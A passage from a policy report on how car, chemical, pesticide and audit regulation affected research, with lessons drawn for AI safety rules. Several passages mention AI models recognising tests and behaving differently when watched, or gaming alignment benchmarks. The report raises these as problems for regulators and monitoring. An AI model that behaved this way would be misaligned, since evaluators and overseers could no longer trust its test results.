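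The EPA had sources of information besides the carmakers. Engelhard wanted to sell converters, so it had a commercial reason to contradict its customers' claims that they could not meet the limits. Engelhard officials told the agency that Chrysler had switched suppliers to punish the company for doing so, while Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons. In December 1972 the EPA certified that a Honda engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, which made it harder for Ford and Chrysler to ask Congress for weaker rules.

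Congress also asked the EPA to commission an independent study of technical feasibility from the National Academy of Sciences. In 1973, the Academy's committee considered it highly probable that most manufacturers could pass the 1975 certification test under certain conditions. AI regulators can also compare competitors, but Honda could hand over an engine for testing, whereas an AI developer that has solved a safety problem may have to reveal valuable details of its model to prove it.

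General Motors eventually broke with Ford and Chrysler. Its officials told Congress that catalytic converters were ready and would save enough fuel to offset their $150 price. Converters cleaned the exhaust after combustion, so engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. The company also needed to recover what it had spent developing them. Once a large company had invested in meeting the rule, it had less to gain from a weaker rule.

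### Evidence that companies did more research

Figures for the carmakers' research spending are sparse. Dexter cites a 1975 estimate that General Motors had invested about $215 million in developing oxidising converters, the type it used that year. The estimate comes from a single outside observer and does not show what the company would have spent without the Act.

The response also varied between companies. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008) reports that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research and equipment. It also cites a suggestion by the economists David Gerard and Lester Lave that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect the EPA to enforce the law. If so, companies facing the same limit did different amounts of research because they had different expectations about enforcement.

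Patents provide a longer record. For *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007), Lee, Veloso and Hounshell collected 2,098 successful US patent applications for emission-control technology that companies filed between 1970 and 1998. They searched by keyword and patent class and read the abstracts to remove unrelated inventions, such as catalysts for power stations. They measured the strictness of regulation by the estimated cost of the emission-control equipment carmakers had to install. They tested whether companies filed more of these applications when this cost rose, allowing for the overall level of car patenting.

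Higher compliance costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods around the two most demanding federal laws. The relationship was much stronger in the earlier period. Patenting began to fall in the mid-1970s, as the government postponed the limits, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s. Lee and colleagues suggest that the industry may by then have already developed the technology for the next limits but thought it could not perfect that technology in time.

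*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), the final version of the study, concludes that this kind of regulation can drive companies to invest in innovation. It also finds that American companies became more innovative than foreign ones in the US market, but only early in the regulatory period.

The statistical result depends on how the researchers treat time. In a 2007 paper, the same team estimated one average effect for the whole period and found no significant link between compliance costs and emission-control patents (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). They attributed this to the 1980s, when the rules hardly changed, and noted that patenting was higher in the years around the major laws. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence would be more robust if the link appeared under both methods.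 Patenting may also have risen because companies patented more of the research they were already doing.

Carmakers would probably have done less without the law. Johnson notes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. A carmaker that spent heavily on cleaner exhaust would have raised its prices for a benefit that went mostly to other people.

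Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the additional research came at the expense of other programmes. It matters little for redirection whether the money was new or came from work on faster engines, but it would be a bigger problem if the companies had taken engineers from crash safety. There is no sign of this in the patent record, since crash-safety patents also increased in the 1970s.

### Suppliers did much of the inventing

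Suppliers filed about 55% of the emission-control patents in the study by Lee and colleagues. Of the 15 companies with the most patents, five were carmakers and ten were suppliers, including Engelhard, the glass company Corning and the German engineering company Bosch. A measure of only the carmakers' own research would have missed more than half of these inventions.

The three-way converter, which eventually became standard, illustrates how the work was divided. The converters of 1975 removed hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but not nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter could remove all three, but only if the engine kept the ratio of air to fuel close to 14.5 to 1. Too much air left nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, and too much fuel left the other two pollutants.

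Volvo and Saab worked with suppliers to solve this problem. Bosch developed a sensor that measured oxygen in the exhaust, so that an electronic system could keep correcting the mixture. Engelhard developed a catalyst of platinum and rhodium. In early 1975, General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs called the technology "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976, California announced that four Volvos with the system had averaged 0.20 grams of hydrocarbons, 2.8 of carbon monoxide and 0.17 of nitrogen oxides per mile, all below the Act's original limits. The cars also used less fuel than the more polluting Volvos on sale in other states.

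According to Dexter, companies outside the car industry developed the core of this technology, although Ford and General Motors had spent large sums on converters. The Swedish carmakers had a commercial motive as well. Rising labour costs and a strong currency were hurting their American sales, so they tried to compete on technology.

Buying from outsiders can therefore increase research, but the effect depends heavily on what the customer needs. A carmaker needed a device that would lower the measured emissions, so a supplier with a better catalyst could win a large contract. A company that only needs to prove it ran a standard test has little reason to pay for a better test. A catalyst company could also buy a car and experiment on it, while an interpretability company needs the developer's permission to look inside a closed model. Outsiders can experiment freely on models whose parameters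 anyone can download, but the methods they develop may not transfer to the most advanced systems.

### Airbags: research without a lasting product

In 1970, the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used a 1966 motor vehicle safety law to require crash protection that worked without any action by the passenger, which in practice mainly meant airbags. Carmakers were to install it for front seats by July 1973 and for all seats a year later. The rule also set a performance test in which a car hit a barrier at 30 miles per hour and the dummy inside could not suffer more than a specified level of injury.

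General Motors fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for field trials in the 1973 model year and ordered 100,000 sensor systems. But it sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, and then withdrew the option. Ford preferred a device that kept the car from starting until the occupants buckled up, which NHTSA had accepted as an alternative. Airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years.

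Gerard and Lave (2007) compared the airbag and exhaust rules in *Experiments in technology forcing*. They concluded that the different outcomes came from politics and the regulatory process, not the cost or complexity of the technologies. In earlier work, they pointed to differences in who could postpone the deadlines. NHTSA could delay its own standard, so carmakers had good reason to keep pressing the agency. The EPA had much less discretion under the Clean Air Act, and carmakers that wanted a longer delay had to persuade Congress.

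Lee and colleagues objected that a device's introduction alone does not show how complex the technology is, especially when carmakers and suppliers have to develop it together. They also found that the airbag dispute had not stopped research. Companies filed 6,357 successful patent applications for car safety technology between 1968 and 1998, and the number rose and fell in much the same pattern as emissions patents. Higher compliance costs were associated with more airbag patents but not with more seat-belt patents, which makes sense because seat belts already worked and the main problem was that people did not wear them.

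General Motors also continued to fund safety research and development. It reported spending $347 million in 1975 and $512 million in 1979, although inflation accounts for most of the increase. The airbag rule may therefore have supported years of research while protecting very few people, even though the graph of patents alone would make it look like a success.

### From new standards to recalls

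In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that NHTSA moved away from writing forward-looking standards during the 1970s and relied increasingly on recalls. Courts had made new standards difficult to defend. In 1972, for example, a federal appeals court sent the airbag rule back because the agency had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for laboratories to get consistent results. Judges were much more willing to uphold recalls, which only required the agency to show that a particular car had a defect.

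If a steering part breaks, a recall requires the manufacturer to find the fault and replace the part, usually with known engineering. The manufacturer does not have to make the next generation of cars safer than any existing one. Recalls also depend on owners responding, and the National Academies reported in the early 1970s that only 30% to 50% of owners responded to safety recalls.

AI regulators could drift in the same direction. The EU's AI Office would find it easier to investigate a reported incident, which is a definite problem, than to demand better deception tests, which would require it to defend a judgment about unfinished science. If its officials mostly pursued incidents, developers would probably get faster at fixing known failures. That would be useful, and easier with software than with cars, but it would create little demand for research on failures nobody has seen yet.

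### Volkswagen's defeat device

Even with a numerical limit and a test on the product, engineers may work on passing the test rather than meeting the limit. In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with a defeat device, software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls fully only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

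Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. In the accompanying statement of facts, it admitted that its staff had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new US emissions limits and attract enough buyers. Engineers instead wrote software that used signals such as the car's speed to detect whether it was being tested in a laboratory.

They later improved the deception. When some customers' cars had hardware failures in 2012, engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They added a check of the steering wheel's angle, because drivers turn the wheel on the road but not in the laboratory. This was skilled work on emissions systems, and an outsider who saw only staff time or project titles could have mistaken it for pollution research.

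Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure emissions from cars driven on ordinary roads. Regulators could then compare emissions in the laboratory with those in normal use. Four decades earlier, the science academy's committee had pointed out that there was no simple, reliable instrument for checking the emissions of cars already on the road, and suggested that the EPA might have to stimulate the research needed to produce one.

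Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. Monitoring a model in real use is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road. It may reveal common misbehaviour, but it offers much less assurance against a rare catastrophe, because the first clear observation could come too late.

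### Which conditions hold for AI models

*When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) reviews the research on pollution rules and lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely. Several clearly hold for AI. Leading developers spend billions on research, compete with one another and are used to inventing new methods. They would also lose a great deal by leaving the European market, much as Volvo and Honda would have by leaving the United States.

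Hart also emphasises that companies need to see a promising technical route. Converters offered one in 1970. He contrasts this with California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles, which he says led to a decade of lobbying and litigation but little vehicle development. Lee and colleagues, however, credit that rule with encouraging very low-emission cars, including hybrids. AI developers probably have a promising technical route for filters that block help with biological weapons, because they can build on existing classifiers and test them against attackers. It is much less clear which methods would work against loss of control.

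The largest difference between regulating cars and regulating AI is in measurement. Carbon monoxide from any car can be measured in grams. AI regulators have no comparable unit for loss of control, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. They could set a numerical limit for a narrower problem, such as how often skilled attackers can get a model to help with a weapon within a fixed time. They would have to keep updating the attacks, but developers would at least have a target they had not set themselves.

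The legal pressure is also weaker, because the EU does not require a certificate before release and mostly lets developers set their own limit on acceptable risk. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval, which is closer to the American system for cars. Approval would encourage research only if officials had a test that distinguished safe models from unsafe ones and were willing to refuse approval to models that failed it.

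Hart adds that companies are more likely to innovate if they expect the rules to become stricter. The Code of Practice has an advantage here because its state-of-the-art requirement rises without a new law. Congress could give carmakers a target five years ahead because it knew roughly what a 1975 car would be like, but AI regulators cannot assume they know what a model will be like in five years. They would have to revise their tests far more often than the EPA did, while still giving developers enough time to do the research.

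## Chemical regulation: a duty to test and register

Chemical regulation resembles most AI safety rules more closely than exhaust limits do. Exhaust limits set carmakers a numerical target, while most AI safety rules require developers to provide test results and documents. Makers of industrial chemicals and pesticides have had to test their products and report the results for decades, and several studies have measured the effect on their research. The testing requirements often moved researchers into compliance work. Research on safer products was more common where regulators threatened to take a product off the market.

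### How REACH works

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), came into force in 2007. Until then, companies had to test new chemicals but could keep selling about 100,000 older ones with very little safety data, so it was often cheaper to keep using an untested old chemical than to invent a new one. REACH removed most of that advantage. Companies now have to collect safety information, use it to manage risks, and pass it on to the businesses that use the chemicals, according to the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018).

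The law works in four steps:

1. **Registration.** A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki. The data requirements grow with the tonnage. At one tonne, basic properties and short laboratory tests are usually enough. From 10 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report, and from 100 tonnes it generally needs longer animal studies.
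2. **Data sharing.** Companies registering the same substance submit a joint file and split the cost of the tests. Latecomers buy access to the existing data.
3. **Evaluation.** ECHA examines companies' proposals for new animal tests and checks a sample of the files in depth. National authorities investigate substances they suspect of being dangerous.
4. **Authorisation or restriction.** ECHA puts substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer, on a public "candidate list". The Commission can move them from there to the authorisation list, which sets a date after which nobody may use them without permission. Applicants have to analyse the alternatives. The Commission can also restrict a substance directly, by banning it or limiting its uses.

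The first three steps require companies to test and document their chemicals, and a company can meet these requirements even for a very harmful chemical, as long as its file is complete. Authorisation and restriction are bans, with or without exceptions, so a company that wants to stay in the business may have to find another chemical.

These rules are unlikely to change much soon. On 27 April 2026, the European Parliament's environment committee announced that the Commission would not go ahead with a revision it had planned for years (Lorusso, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, 2026). In August, The Brussels Times reported that nobody expected major changes to REACH in the near future (*EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor*, 2026). The EU has instead been simplifying related rules, with a deal in June on cosmetics, fertilisers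 and labelling (European Parliament, *Chemicals*, 2026).

### Researchers moved to compliance work

Industry expected little innovation from REACH. In 2005, before the law passed, the consultancy KPMG studied its likely effects on four sectors, including cars and electronics. Industry associations paid for the study, and Times Higher Education reported the result in *REACH unlikely to be catalyst for innovation, finds impact assessment*.

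The Commission later paid for two evaluations of REACH's actual effects. For the first, the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services (CSES), a British consultancy, surveyed 500 companies in September 2011, after the first registration deadline. About 63% linked REACH to the diversion of resources from research. The Commission took their answer to mean that diversion had happened, but according to CHEManager's *Cefic Leader Concerned REACH Stifles Innovation* (2012), they said that REACH "could lead to" it. The president of Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, used the figure to argue that compliance was holding back innovation.

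The same survey found that nearly half of the companies that reported a diversion had also increased their total research spending to compensate. It also found that 40% of companies had seen a shift in research or other innovative work towards health, safety and environmental protection that would not otherwise have happened. If that is accurate, REACH redirected some research while also moving researchers into paperwork. But only 5% of companies had fundamentally reconsidered the direction of their research, so most of the shifts were probably small.

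The second evaluation, the European Commission's *Monitoring the Impacts of REACH on Innovation, Competitiveness and SMEs* (2015), covered the years around the 2013 registration deadline. The consultants surveyed 1,076 companies by phone and another 566 online. About a third of companies said they had moved research staff to compliance, with a fifth of all companies doing so temporarily and an eighth permanently. The report's summary says "nearly half" of companies transferred research resources, which doesn't match the detailed results. That figure may include every company that did not answer "no", since 53.4% said they had moved nobody.

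Of the companies that moved researchers, 75 also reported how many. Among these, 36% moved less than a tenth of their research staff, 28% moved between 11% and 25%, and 23% moved between 26% and 50%. Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 20%. If a third of all companies moved a fifth of their researchers, the total would be roughly 7% of research staff, much of it only temporarily. This estimate is crude because it gives a tiny company the same weight as BASF and relies on answers from companies that may have wanted the burden to look heavy.

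The burden might also have been heavier if all companies had obeyed the law. According to *Final report of the second REACH enforcement project published*, inspectors visited 1,181 companies in 29 countries in 2011 and 2012 and found that 67% had broken at least one provision of REACH or the related labelling law. Most of the companies were businesses that mix or use chemicals.

Small companies were least able to avoid the problem. In a very small firm, the same chemist, who is sometimes also the owner, may be responsible for both research and REACH, so time spent on a registration file is taken from research. Large companies more often had a dedicated REACH manager, but they also do most of the industry's research, and they made up 39% of the companies that moved research staff.

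Neither evaluation reports which kind of research lost staff. A company that took a chemist off a project to find a less toxic solvent lost safety research, which is the kind of displacement that matters for AI. Taking a chemist off work on a brighter paint would reduce only product research. The surveys therefore show that testing and registration can take staff away from research, but not that they take staff from safety research in particular.

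Companies' claims of new research also warrant caution. In the phone survey, 26% of companies said REACH had increased their research activity, against 8% in the online survey, whose respondents seemed to know the law better. About a fifth in each survey said they had launched new products or services using knowledge gained through compliance. When the consultants followed up with 83 of these companies, 28 replied and only six could identify an opportunity they had realised. One had launched flame retardants to replace HBCDD, a chemical on the authorisation list.

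### Bans and the search for substitutes

HBCDD is a useful example because the pressure came from the prospect of a ban and not from the registration file. The European Commission's 2015 study asked companies separately how they had responded when a substance they made or used appeared on the candidate list or the authorisation list:

| Phone survey | Candidate list | Authorisation list |
|---|---|---|
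| Companies with a listed substance | 30% | 17.2% |
| Of these, tried to develop a new substance | 9.4% | 14.8% |
| Of these, looked for a different formulation using existing substances | 30.1% | 27.2% |

Companies more often tried to develop something new at the stage where a substance had an end date. This fits the idea that a firmer threat leads to more ambitious research, although the two groups of companies were not the same and the difference is small. Even at that stage, companies were almost twice as likely to reformulate with existing chemicals. Across the whole sample, the candidate list led only about 3% of companies to try to develop a new substance.

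Much of the pressure came from customers. In the online survey, 39% of respondents had customers who asked them to remove listed substances from their products. Customers often asked as soon as a substance appeared on the candidate list, before any ban, and sometimes when the product contained so little of it that the law hardly applied. Suppliers usually substituted another chemical from their existing range, often choosing it because it was not on the list, without carefully comparing its hazards. Some customers ended up with a worse product, such as lower-quality printing ink.

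A list can also discourage research. Lead users hesitated to invest in an alternative that might itself be listed a few years later. Others complained that a few years was too short to replace a substance that had taken decades to perfect. Several interviewees expected that a company with no substitute in sight would simply apply for authorisation, which cost around €230,000, though the consultants found no case of this. Smaller companies described doing expensive research only to prove to the authorities that they had looked at alternatives, after which they received permission to carry on.

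Registration sometimes unintentionally had an effect similar to a ban. Registering the 2,998 substances in the 2013 round cost about €459 million, or roughly €153,000 each, and manufacturers dropped some chemicals that did not sell well enough to justify the cost. Half of the affected customers in the phone survey did research to identify an alternative, and about a quarter changed their manufacturing process so that they no longer needed the substance. But manufacturers dropped these chemicals because they were unprofitable, not because they were dangerous, so there was no particular reason for the replacements to be safer.

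In its 2018 review, the Commission wanted to simplify authorisation and listed incomplete or non-compliant registration files among the main problems. Environmental groups objected to the whole approach. In *Position paper on the REACH review 2018*, written for the European Environmental Bureau, Romano, Vitali and Santos (2019) complained that the Commission had run the review under a programme for reducing burdens on industry instead of burdens on health and the environment. Their complaint also applies to the innovation studies. The 2015 study did not assess health or environmental benefits, so its results can show that a testing duty was expensive for researchers, but not whether the benefits justified the expense.

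### Pesticides: half the research budget

Pesticide makers provide the clearest measurement of how much research spending goes to testing, because for decades they reported testing and research separately. American law became much stricter in 1972, when Congress told the EPA to assess long-term health effects and harm to wildlife, and to re-examine pesticides already on sale. A new pesticide could eventually require up to 70 types of test. *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, a 1998 article by Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, reports the results. Both were economists at the US Department of Agriculture, but their figures for testing costs came from the pesticide industry's trade association.

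| US pesticide industry | Early 1970s | Late 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Health and environmental testing, share of research spending | 14% (1970) | 47% (1989) |
| Time to develop a product | 7 years (1970) | 11 years (1989) |
| New chemical pesticides | 46 (1972–76) | 30 (1985–89) |
| New registrations for vegetables and other minor crops | 62 (1972–76) | 15 (1985–89) |

The share of the research budget left for everything else, such as inventing compounds and trying them out in fields, fell from 86% to 53%. With a constant budget, spending on that work would have fallen by 38%. To keep it at its old level, a company would have needed a research budget 62% larger.

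Companies would have done some of the testing without the law, as Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo point out, because farmers care somewhat about their own safety and their water. They also tried to separate regulation from other causes of the decline in new products, using data on the 20 largest companies from 1972 to 1991. After allowing for research spending, market growth and the arrival of foreign competitors, they found that a 10% rise in their measures of regulation went with 15% to 20% fewer new pesticides. The relationship was clear only in the first half of the period.

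*Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* also found that stricter regulation made new pesticides less toxic. A 10% rise in testing costs, about $1.5 million per pesticide, increased the number of new products in the less toxic category by 5%. According to the paper's 1995 working version, the industry had to spend about $29 million on testing to change the toxicity of one new pesticide.

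This result is less solid than the one on the number of products, because it relies on only 18 yearly observations. In the raw counts, new pesticides with chronic health effects dropped from at least six in 1972–76 to one in 1985–89, but the number with any of the toxic effects studied, including harm to fish and wildlife, was about 60% of the number of new registrations in both periods. The EPA seems to have been good at keeping out chemicals that cause cancer or other long-term illness, but much less effective at keeping out those with other toxic effects.

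The testing duty could change what companies invented because the EPA could refuse to register a pesticide that did badly, or cancel one already on sale. After it banned DDT and several similar chemicals that persist in the environment, companies concentrated on compounds that break down quickly. A company that expects a toxic compound to fail has a good reason to drop it before paying for years of animal studies. If the EPA had no power to refuse or cancel registration, the company would still have to pay for the tests but could sell the compound anyway.

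Regulation also changed who did the research. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo found in *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry* that regulation favoured large firms over small ones and encouraged companies to develop alternatives to chemical pesticides. The number of companies doing substantial pesticide research fell from 33 to 19 between 1972 and 1989. A count of pesticide registrations misses some of the safest products, such as crops bred or modified to resist pests, because they need no new chemical.

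Costs have continued to rise. Phillips McDougall, a consultancy working for the industry's trade associations, estimated in 2016 that discovering, developing and registering a new active ingredient cost $152 million in 1995 and $286 million in 2010–14. Part of the increase is inflation. Registration and the safety tests done during development made up just under 30% of the 1995 cost and about a third of the 2010–14 cost, so their share grew much more slowly than in the 1970s and 1980s. The associations had an interest in a high total because they used the estimates to argue against further requirements.

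The cost of a new ingredient also excludes what companies spend to keep old ones approved. Regulators periodically re-examine approved pesticides, often under newer testing rules, and the manufacturer pays for the extra studies. These studies may reveal previously unknown harms, but they take up toxicologists' time without helping to develop safer products. Companies with more products on sale have to do more of this work.

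### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

Much of the testing behind the pesticides of the 1970s was worthless. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, near Chicago, was one of the largest commercial testing laboratories in the United States. Manufacturers hired it to feed their chemicals to rats, mice and other animals and report the effects, and regulators approved products based on its reports.

In 1976, Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined one of the laboratory's rat studies and found the results implausible. Investigators later found invented data and missing records across many studies. A faulty automatic watering system left one animal room so wet that employees called it "the Swamp". Many animals died there, and staff sometimes found the bodies too late to examine them, which the records abbreviated as "TBD", for "too badly decomposed". The laboratory replaced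 dead animals with new ones and reported the studies as if nothing had gone wrong.

In 1983, a federal jury convicted three of the laboratory's former officials of fraud. The EPA and its Canadian counterpart had to review hundreds of studies supporting pesticides already in use, and found most of the important ones invalid. Manufacturers then had to spend more of their research money repeating tests they had already paid for, to produce knowledge that everyone thought they already had.

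The FDA responded by issuing rules on good laboratory practice in 1978. The OECD adopted international principles in 1981, and the EPA issued its own rules in 1983. These rules require a laboratory to name one scientist responsible for each study, write the plan in advance, record any departure from it, and keep the raw data and samples so that inspectors can reconstruct what happened. A quality assurance unit that takes no part in the study must check the work. REACH requires new toxicity tests to meet these standards.

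Good laboratory practice makes it much harder to fabricate animal data, but it does less to ensure that a study answers the right question. A laboratory can follow the plan, keep every record and still use a test that is too crude to detect the harm. John Peterson Myers and colleagues argued in 2009 that this had happened with bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They said regulators gave too much weight to a few industry-funded studies that followed good laboratory practice, and too little to many academic experiments that used more sensitive methods but lacked the official paperwork. Regulators replied that many of the academic studies were small or hard to reproduce. Whichever side was right, the rules gave manufacturers a reason to order the established test, since a regulator was sure to accept it.

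### Whether required testing built a science

Defenders of testing duties can fairly reply that by making companies buy millions of dollars' worth of tests every year, governments created steady work for toxicologists, and with it university courses, journals and specialist laboratories. These toxicologists could then do research as well as routine tests. The high cost of animal studies also created a market for cheaper methods.

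Some of this clearly happened. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Bruce Ames developed a test that uses bacteria to detect chemicals that damage DNA. The test takes days, while a cancer study in rodents takes about two years. Companies around the world adopted it. But Ames worked at a public university with public money. Testing duties helped spread his method, but it's much less clear that they led him to invent it.

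REACH offers a more direct financial incentive. Companies may be able to avoid an animal test by using a computer model to predict a substance's toxicity from its structure, or by using data from a similar chemical ("read-across"). The European Commission's 2015 study estimated that registering chemicals in the 10-to-100-tonne range by 2018 would cost up to €1,136 million if regulators did not accept these methods in time, compared with an original estimate of €581 million. The difference is a strong reason to improve the methods, but only if companies expect ECHA to accept the results. In the earlier CSES survey, nearly half of the companies said read-across had reduced the need for testing, but respondents also complained that ECHA was very strict about it.

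The agency had reason to be strict, because a company that wants to avoid an expensive test will be tempted to call two chemicals similar when they aren't. But companies have no reason to pay for developing good methods if the regulator accepts every shortcut or rejects them all. A testing duty therefore encourages research on methods only when the regulator has enough experts to tell a good new method from a bad one.

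Banning the old test puts more pressure on companies. The EU phased out animal testing for cosmetics and fully banned the sale of newly animal-tested cosmetics in 2013, so companies needed other ways to show that new ingredients were safe. Human skin grown from cells in the laboratory has replaced rabbits in some tests for skin damage. Here too the law was not the only cause, since L'Oréal had been growing skin long before the ban. The ban also worked best for simple effects such as irritation, and scientists still struggle to predict cancer or harm to fertility without animals.

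### What carries over to AI

Under both REACH registration and the EU's duty to evaluate AI models, the company runs the tests, interprets them and sends a file to an agency that can examine only some of it closely. The chemical record suggests that such a duty will take up research staff. REACH took up perhaps 7% of them, and pesticide rules took up much more because every product needed its own long series of studies.

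An AI developer that moved a similar share of its researchers could lose much of its safety research. The surveys do not show which projects the chemical companies' researchers left, but at a frontier developer, the people who know how to test a model for dangerous abilities are often the safety researchers. Losing 7% of all research staff would be tolerable if the loss were spread evenly, but if it came entirely from safety, it could remove most of the safety effort at a company like Anthropic, where safety work takes about 6% of research computing.

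Frontier developers have more ways to limit the disruption from a mandate than a small paint company does. They are rich, they can plan for the deadlines, and AI agents can already write much of the documentation and run many of the tests. This makes permanent displacement less likely than we would expect from the pesticide figures, provided that developers keep the researchers they free up working on safety.

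Sharing data will save AI developers less than it saved chemical companies. Benzene has the same properties whoever makes it, so ten manufacturers can pay for one study together. AI models differ, so a developer cannot use a competitor's result to show that its own model is safe. Developers can still share test methods, which would leave more money for improving the tests.

Chemical tests also stay useful for much longer than tests of AI models, which become outdated within a year or two as models learn to solve or recognise them. A rat study from 1990 can still be informative if the laboratory did it properly, because the chemical has not changed and being tested does not affect how it behaves. The need to keep inventing new tests could make a testing duty produce more research for AI than it did for chemicals. But if regulators settle on a fixed set of tests, as toxicologists did with their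 standard animal studies, developers will have a strong incentive to keep running them after they have stopped working.

An AI version of good laboratory practice would be worth having because, like the original, it would make selective reporting harder. Developers could register their test plans in advance, keep every result and let an independent unit inspect the records, so that they could not easily run an evaluation ten times and report only the best outcome. It would not help with a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, since accurate records of those tests would not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

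The threat of a ban, the part of chemical regulation with the best record of encouraging safer products, has only a partial equivalent in AI. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but the EU has no candidate list for AI, meaning a public list of methods or properties that developers will have to give up by a certain date. A regulator might, for example, announce that in three years it will no longer accept models whose written reasoning cannot be monitored. Developers' customers would probably start asking about it straight away, as customers did with chemicals. Experience with REACH also suggests two problems with such a list. Where an easy alternative existed, developers would switch to it without much research and perhaps without much gain in safety. Where none existed, they would ask for exceptions, and the regulator would have to decide whether they had seriously looked for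 an alternative.

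## Paperwork and outsourced testing

Chemical companies had to produce data about their chemicals. Many AI safety rules instead require a company to explain how it manages risk, and a regulator or auditor checks the explanation. Sceptics expect developers to satisfy such rules with new offices, documents and outsourced tests while their research carries on much as before. Studies of employment law, auditing and pollution control partly support this view.

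### Symbolic compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned job discrimination in the United States but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how 346 organisations responded. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote anti-discrimination policies and created complaint procedures. These measures showed that employers took the law seriously but did not necessarily change whom they hired or promoted.

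Symbolic compliance means meeting a legal duty through visible structures, such as a new office, whether or not they change the conduct the law regulates. It doesn't require bad faith, and the people in the office may work hard and believe in what they do.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges increasingly treated the existence of a policy or complaint procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether it worked. By creating these policies and procedures, employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

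Something similar may be happening in AI. Anthropic wrote its own safety policy in 2023, and the EU and California later made similar documents compulsory. The Code of Practice lets each developer judge what resources are "appropriate", so the habits of the leading companies will probably shape what the AI Office expects.

Some such structures do have an effect, however. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to bring more women and Black employees into management. Employers that made particular people responsible for progress saw the broadest gains. This is mildly encouraging for the Code's rules on risk responsibility, although those rules make people responsible for managing risk rather than producing research.

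### Auditing the procedure instead of the result

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread through British public life, but auditors could rarely judge for themselves whether a hospital treated its patients well. Instead, they checked whether it had a quality-control system and whether staff followed it.

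Power thought audits could fail in two ways. In what he called decoupling, a separate office supplies the auditors with documents while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, because staff start to prefer tasks that look good to the auditors.

Audit requirements would be worse for safety research if they shaped what researchers worked on (colonisation) than if a separate compliance office handled them (decoupling). A separate office costs money but doesn't change the research. Under colonisation, an interpretability team might drop an uncertain project in favour of one that yields a score for the next Model Report. The company's safety budget would look the same in both cases.

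AI auditors can currently do little more than check procedures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the benchmark, but that is little evidence of how risky the model is.

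### When companies write their own plans

Under management-based regulation, the government requires each company to study its own risks and write a plan for managing them, but does not prescribe a technology or a result. American food processors, for example, have to identify where contamination could occur and decide how to prevent it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that this approach makes sense where companies differ too much for one prescribed solution to work and the regulator cannot easily measure results.

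Frontier AI fits that description, which helps explain why the EU and California both rely on safety frameworks. But a regulator that cannot measure results will also struggle to tell a serious plan from a well-written one. Coglianese and Lazer recognised that a company whose interests differ from the public's may write a plan without acting on it. A rule that requires a plan encourages symbolic compliance because the plan is itself a visible structure, and it encourages the kind of audit Power describes because the plan is the easiest thing to check.

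In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. In the best-known test of such rules, *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Plants under the rules cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its rule and then faded.

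The factories reported their own releases, so some of the drop could reflect better paperwork. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that companies ignore plans they write for themselves. Planning seems to have made managers look for savings they had overlooked, and the effect may have faded because they had already found the easy ones.

Six years would be a long time in AI, since ChatGPT was only four years old in late 2026. However, Bennear measured pollution, not research. Factories can prevent a good deal of pollution without new knowledge, by fixing leaks or switching to a known solvent. An AI developer that had to write a careful plan might similarly discover that half its internal agents ran without monitoring, and fix that with existing tools.

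### Who pays the auditor

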